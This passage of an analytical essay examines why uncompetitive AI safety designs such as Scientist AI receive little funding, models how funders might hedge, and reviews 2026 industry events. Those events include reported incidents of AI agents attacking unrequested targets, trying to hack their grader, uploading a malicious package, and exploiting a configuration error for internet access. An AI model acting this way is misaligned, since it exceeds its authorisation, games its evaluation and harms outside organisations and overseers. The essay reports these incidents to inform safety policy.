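Rubi Hudson, the person in the first row, studied manipulation by predictors. Researchers could study such questions using small or publicly downloadable models, so expense doesn't explain why there were so few experiments. The premise is a better explanation. But many researchers also doubted that a predictor would remain safe at much higher levels of ability, and that doubt could have discouraged them just as much.

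The gatekeeper is better evidence against the idea that researchers simply go where experiments are cheap. The 2023 survey puts the British government's commitment to this line of work at roughly £50 million. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* reports Ord's estimate of worldwide spending on reducing AI risk in 2020 as $10 million to $50 million. The British commitment exceeds the top of that range, though ARIA's money covers several years. A funder was willing to pay for slow and difficult research when the result could be attached to an agent and might improve its performance.

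The staffing of theoretical work suggests that the premise did not cause the neglect. The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, is trying to explain the behaviour of neural networks precisely enough to predict when an unfamiliar input would make one misbehave. This places no limit on what developers may build, so the premise gives nobody a reason to avoid it. Yet only an estimated one to ten people worked on the agenda in both 2024 and 2025. Scientist AI and at least seven other agendas had the same estimate in 2025, including theories of the concepts that AI systems learn and of how to keep AI systems open to correction. Difficult research without an immediate use normally has a very small staff, so an agenda's small staff can be explained without assuming that it is uncompetitive.

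Investors and grant-makers have also backed replacements. Conjecture raised millions of dollars from private investors, some of whom it did not name. The 2024 review also lists more than ten people, including Ziming Liu and Eric Michaud, who wanted to extract what a neural network had learned and rebuild it in a form whose behaviour could be formally verified. The review summarises their eventual aim as "Replace AGI". Their project had an advantage over cognitive emulation because it could start from existing models and produce useful interpretability research along the way.

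### Add-ons and replacements in the four agendas

Research on oracles fits the prediction best. The 2025 review has no entry for oracles as complete systems, but work on getting honest answers from ordinary models is doing well. Between 20 and 40 people work on extracting what a model knows but does not say, and between 10 and 50 work on detecting lies. Anthropic also asks for more research on honesty. But most of these researchers did not come to the subject through oracles, so it is unclear whether this work survived from the older agenda or developed separately.

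The prediction is difficult to test for CAIS because no laboratory set out to build all of it and funders had no project to abandon. Drexler's idea of using some AI systems to check others has lasted. More than 100 people work on safeguards such as classifiers and monitors, which the 2025 review's website describes as "scalable and hardened things on top of an unsafe model". General models displaced narrow services because of competition between products, and this would have happened whatever safety researchers believed about competition.

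Either the premise or a shortage of time or money could explain Conjecture's record. The company released Tactics, which runs on other companies' language models, while cognitive emulation has no entry in the 2025 review. But the roadmap put Tactics first and emulation last, so a project that ran short would have left the same record. Conjecture's original decision also went against the premise, because it moved from interpretability research that others could use to a design they couldn't, and its investors continued to support it. Outsiders may have not worked on emulation because they thought the design uncompetitive, as the reader quoted earlier did, or because Conjecture had given them nothing to work on.

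The premise probably influenced which ideas researchers kept in these three agendas. It explains less about why so few people work on each one, since company payrolls and the difficulty of the research account for much of that. The case for the premise's influence is strongest for oracles, where few people took up the published designs even though experiments were affordable.

The case that the premise caused the neglect is weakest for Scientist AI. Its guardrail is an add-on and has made the agenda easier to support, but work on the replacement part has continued. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* still centres on the Predictor, and so does the 2026 safety argument. By 2025, the agenda's funders also included the Future of Life Institute and Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy that paid for the 2025 survey. LawZero was less than six months old when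 the period covered by that survey ended, which is enough to explain a small staff. If its funders later kept funding the guardrail but stopped funding the Predictor while it was passing its technical tests, that would be much better evidence that the premise causes neglect than the present counts.

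## Does the research portfolio hedge against both kinds of world?

Few people work on replacements for agents, and that may be a good division of the field's effort. Funding a design with a high alignment tax achieves little in a competitive world, because rivals won't adopt it. In a coordinated world, the same design could prevent a disaster that low-tax methods would not. Funders don't know which world they will face, so they have to decide whether to fund only low-tax methods or hedge by also funding high-tax designs.

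### A model of the choice

Suppose there are two kinds of safety method. Competitive methods, such as monitors for existing agents, have probability *A* of working, and developers will use them whether or not the world is coordinated. Uncompetitive designs, such as an oracle or a Scientist AI built in place of an agent, have probability *B* of working, but developers will use them only in a coordinated world, which has probability *q*.

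Success requires either that the competitive methods work, or that they fail but the world is coordinated and the uncompetitive designs work. If these events are independent, the total chance of success is *A + qB(1 − A)*.

Funders have ten units of money, and they spend *x* on cheap methods and *y* on costly designs, with these results:

- *A* = 0.4(1 − e^(−x/2))
- *B* = 0.6(1 − e^(−y/2))

All these numbers are illustrative. No amount of money raises *A* above 0.4 or *B* above 0.6. The limit on *B* is higher because designs that give up more ought to be safer. Every two units spent close about 63% of the remaining gap to the limit, so returns diminish.

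If funders spend everything on competitive methods, the chance of success is about 0.397 whatever the value of *q*. The next table gives the best split of funding for several values of *q*.

| Chance of a coordinated world (*q*) | Units on cheap methods | Units on costly designs | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.0 | 1.0 | 0.398 |
| 5% | 8.1 | 1.9 | 0.404 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 2.7 | 0.417 |
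| 20% | 6.6 | 3.4 | 0.446 |
| 50% | 5.4 | 4.6 | 0.542 |

If *q* is 20%, funders should spend about a third of the money on costly designs, even though these will probably never be used. The hedge is worth it because the last units spent on cheap methods achieve little. The tenth unit raises *A* by only 0.17 percentage points. Spending that unit on costly designs instead would give them a 24% chance of working. Even if *q* is only 2%, this would add about 0.29 points to the chance of success, though the overall gain from hedging would be tiny. If *q* is below about 0.75%, funders should spend nothing on costly designs.

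### Designs that need a large programme

Spending a small amount of money may achieve nothing. If developers could afford to train only a small Scientist AI, for example, it could not replace the leading agents.

Suppose costly designs have no chance of working with less than five units, and follow the same formula from there. If *q* is 20%, splitting the money equally gives a 0.437 chance of success, still better than the 0.397 from spending everything on cheap methods. If *q* is 2%, the equal split gives only 0.374, so funders should spend everything on cheap methods. The two policies break even when *q* is about 9%.

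A grant of one unit would be wasted in this version of the model. In practice, funders could use it for small experiments and commit the other four only if the results were good. They would then risk less on a bad idea but would need to find the rest of the money quickly for a good one.

### Failures with a common cause

The formula assumes that less competitive designs are just as likely to work when competitive methods have failed as when they haven't. Their chances may be lower, because both could fail for the same reason. For instance, a Scientist AI and a company's monitor might learn from the same text and overlook the same unfamiliar hazard.

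With 3.4 units, costly designs work 49% of the time. If they worked only 20% of the time in the cases where cheap methods fail, the total chance of success at *q* = 20% would drop from 0.446 to 0.410. The hedge would still be worthwhile at 20%, and down to about 10%. Funders should therefore prefer costly designs whose likely failures differ from those of cheap methods. If the main worry is that agents will hide their goals from monitors, a system with no goals is a better hedge than a more elaborate monitor.

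The chance of coordination may also depend on whether competitive methods fail. Governments are more likely to require uncompetitive designs after competitive methods have visibly failed. Suppose the chance of coordination is 20% if competitive methods fail and 5% if they work, and that they fail 60% of the time. The average chance is 14%, but uncompetitive designs matter only when competitive methods fail, so funders should use 20%. This assumes that people notice and survive the first serious failure. If they don't, the relevant chance could be lower than the average.

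### Can funders wait?

Funders might prefer to wait until they know which world they are in, but whether they can depends on how long an uncompetitive design takes to develop. Suppose development takes six years, and an agreement signed in 2030 holds back dangerous agents until 2033. A design started in 2026 would be ready a year early, but one started when governments sign the agreement would be three years late.

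Computing power and large training runs can wait until an agreement exists, because governments could then pay for them and money can buy them fairly quickly. Theory, small experiments and the training of researchers who understand the design are harder to speed up, so funders have more reason to pay for these in advance. Funders should also lower their estimate of *q* to exclude agreements that would come too late or end too soon. If only half of the coordinated worlds would leave enough time, a 20% chance of coordination should count as 10%.

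Having a safer design ready may also make coordination more likely, as Bengio and colleagues hope. In the basic model, if the work on costly designs also raised *q* from 20% to 25%, the chance of success would rise by another 1.5 percentage points. In the version with a five-unit minimum, the programme would have to raise *q* from 2% to about 9% to be worthwhile, which is a lot to expect of research.

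### Reasons not to hedge

In the basic model, coordination does no good unless someone has developed a safe but uncompetitive design. That is unrealistic, because an agreement that slows AI development also gives researchers more time to improve competitive safety methods.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to use the time in this way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that proposals for a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of agents. He considers current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, less competitive designs could be redundant in the only world where developers would use them.

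Giving competitive methods a higher limit in a coordinated world adds this effect to the model. The next table compares spending everything on competitive methods with the 6.6 to 3.4 split, at *q* = 20%.

| Limit on *A* in a coordinated world | Everything on cheap methods | Split of 6.6 to 3.4 | Gain from hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (no benefit from extra time) | 0.397 | 0.446 | 4.8 points |
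| 0.7 | 0.457 | 0.475 | 1.8 points |
| 0.9 | 0.497 | 0.495 | −0.2 points |

If extra time makes cheap methods 90% likely to work, spending a third of the money on costly designs is slightly worse than spending nothing on them. A hedge of one unit would still raise the chance of success slightly, from 0.497 to just under 0.500. Extra time is therefore a better reason to keep the hedge small than to have none. The argument is also weaker if another year or two of research can't fix the trouble with agents.

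Another objection is that experienced researchers are scarcer than money. The model treats each unit moved away from cheap methods as average, so moving one loses little progress, but the first people to leave for a new agenda may be unusually good. Suppose their departure sets the cheap methods back by three units' worth of progress and gives the costly designs one. *A* then falls by 0.9 percentage points, while the costly designs add 0.3 points to the chance of success if *q* is 2% and 2.9 points if it is 20%. The move is therefore worthwhile if *q* is 20%, but not if it is 2%.

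The loss is smaller if a new agenda attracts people who would otherwise not work on AI safety. A statistician who wants to work on honest prediction may have no interest in monitoring coding agents. Many people at AI companies who train models to follow instructions would also stay in their jobs whatever grant-makers did, so funding less competitive designs would take little away from that work.

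### Who paid for safety in 2026?

Everything so far depends on *q*, and events in 2026 provided some evidence about it. In February, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor and Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, so it was no longer promising to accept the disadvantage of pausing alone.

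In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that automated AI research could accelerate progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. It says that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace, because the world does not yet have them.

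The same month, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Amodei, the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their performance. He thought an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could have done catastrophic damage. Other companies had incidents too. Gangwar (2026) recalls in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that one of Anthropic's models uploaded a malicious package to the public library that Python programmers use.

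Companies then began to accept some delays. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. It strengthened its defences during the pause, partly by having teams of agents try to escape. The pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

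Reuters also reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that by late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and argues for shared standards so that more cautious developers are not at a disadvantage. Gangwar reports that Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model, from November to January, and introduced a 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones.

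These companies accepted delays without a rule that made their rivals do the same, which counts against the most pessimistic version of the competitiveness premise. But the delays were one-off, lasting eleven days (3% of a year) and six weeks (about 12%), and the companies then went on developing the same kind of system. None of them did anything comparable to replacing its agents with advisers, which would mean giving up some of the agents' work every day.

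### From voluntary promises to rules

Cooperation between companies also increased. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September, the day Amodei published his essay. On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

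According to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*, the companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls worked, bring in an external auditor, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary. It contains no penalties, and no government agency supervises it.

According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies have since committed to hiring external auditors by 31 December 2026 and having minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. These deadlines will make it easier to see which companies keep their promises. But all the measures are checks on existing kinds of system, so even full compliance would create no demand for a replacement.

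Legislation could go further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws on risk assessment, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside AI companies, limits on how fast AI can be used to improve AI, and the overall pace of progress. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a republished Axios article, reports that Amodei also suggested companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His proposed laws would give researchers more time to develop competitive safety methods without requiring anyone to give up agents.

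OpenAI's proposal is closer to what less competitive designs need. It calls for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", which would reduce the advantage of building the most capable system possible. Developers would have to meet safety criteria before passing the first limit, and OpenAI thinks these criteria should focus on how well people can monitor a model. A design like cognitive emulation, which would reason in steps people can understand, might meet such criteria more easily than an ordinary agent.

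OpenAI would measure capability mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A Scientist AI that predicted as well as a leading agent would probably reach the capability limit at the same point, even though it had no goals. If the rule did not distinguish between predicting and acting, it would give developers no reason to choose the non-agentic system, except where that system was easier to monitor.

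Neither proposal was law by early December. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists the obstacles as domestic and global competition, the profit motive and resistance from Trump, whose administration did not want the United States to lose its lead over China. The Information predicted in *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* that OpenAI would soon discover how hard it is to get all the leading developers to agree.

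Safety rules can also fall more heavily on smaller companies, even when they apply to everyone. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large developers can absorb fixed costs that start-ups can't. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, similarly warned against using safety concerns to create an anti-competitive "moat". A $5 million audit, for example, would cost 0.05% of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year, but 10% for one that earns $50 million.

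Checking compliance is difficult even when a company wants to cooperate. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises Anthropic and OpenAI for promising outside evaluators the same access employees have, but says the companies have not fully provided it, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also worries that developers could satisfy a requirement for risk reports without making their systems safer. An agreement not to build agents would need more reliable inspection than this.

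The events of 2026 therefore raise the chance of some coordination more than the chance of coordination strong enough to make developers accept a large, lasting loss of performance for safety. Suppose there is a 50% chance that governments will impose binding safety rules in time, and a one in five chance that such rules would be that strict. Then *q* is 10%. If the chance of rules that strict were only one in 50, *q* would be 1%.

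### What would justify present spending?

The 2025 survey's estimates imply that at most about 1.6% of the people working on the main agendas worked on Scientist AI, the only costly design with its own entry. If staff numbers are a fair guide to spending, that is at most 0.16 of the ten units. In the basic model, 0.16 units is the best amount to spend if *q* is about 0.9%.

That conclusion depends heavily on how quickly returns diminish. If progress were five times slower, *x*/10 or *y*/10 would replace *x*/2 or *y*/2 in the formulas, and ten units would take a method only 63% of the way to its limit. The next table gives the value of *q* at which the present share would be right.

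| Progress on cheap methods | Progress on costly designs | *q* that justifies a 1.6% share |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Fast | 0.9% |
| Fast | Slow | 4% |
| Slow | Fast | 7% |
| Slow | Slow | 34% |

When progress is slow on both, even a funder who thinks coordination has a one in four chance should spend everything on competitive methods, because each extra unit of spending still improves them a good deal. Only in this case can someone who puts *q* at 10% defend the present share. It is reasonable to think this case holds, since the main problems with existing models remain unsolved and more researchers could still make useful progress on them. However, hundreds of people already work on those models and at most ten work on Scientist AI, so the next researcher probably adds more to Scientist AI, unless it needs a much larger team to achieve anything.

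Scientist AI's share is also uncertain, and could be as high as 8% if the count leaves out the company staff who train models to follow instructions. In the basic model, 8% would be the right share if *q* were about 1.6%. The estimates also assume that guaranteed-safe AI adds little burden, because its gatekeeper attaches to an agent. If gatekeepers proved too burdensome for rivals to accept, burdensome designs could already account for about 15% of all the staff, or in the extreme case about half of those outside the companies. A funder would then need to know how much a gatekeeper slows an agent down before deciding whether the field needed more of a hedge.

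If progress is fast on both kinds of method and *q* is 10%, the best share for costly designs is about 27%. Raising the share from 1.6% to 10% would provide about three-fifths of the possible gain, provided that a programme of that size can achieve something. If a costly design needs half of all the money before it has any chance of working, a 10% share would achieve no more than a 1.6% share.
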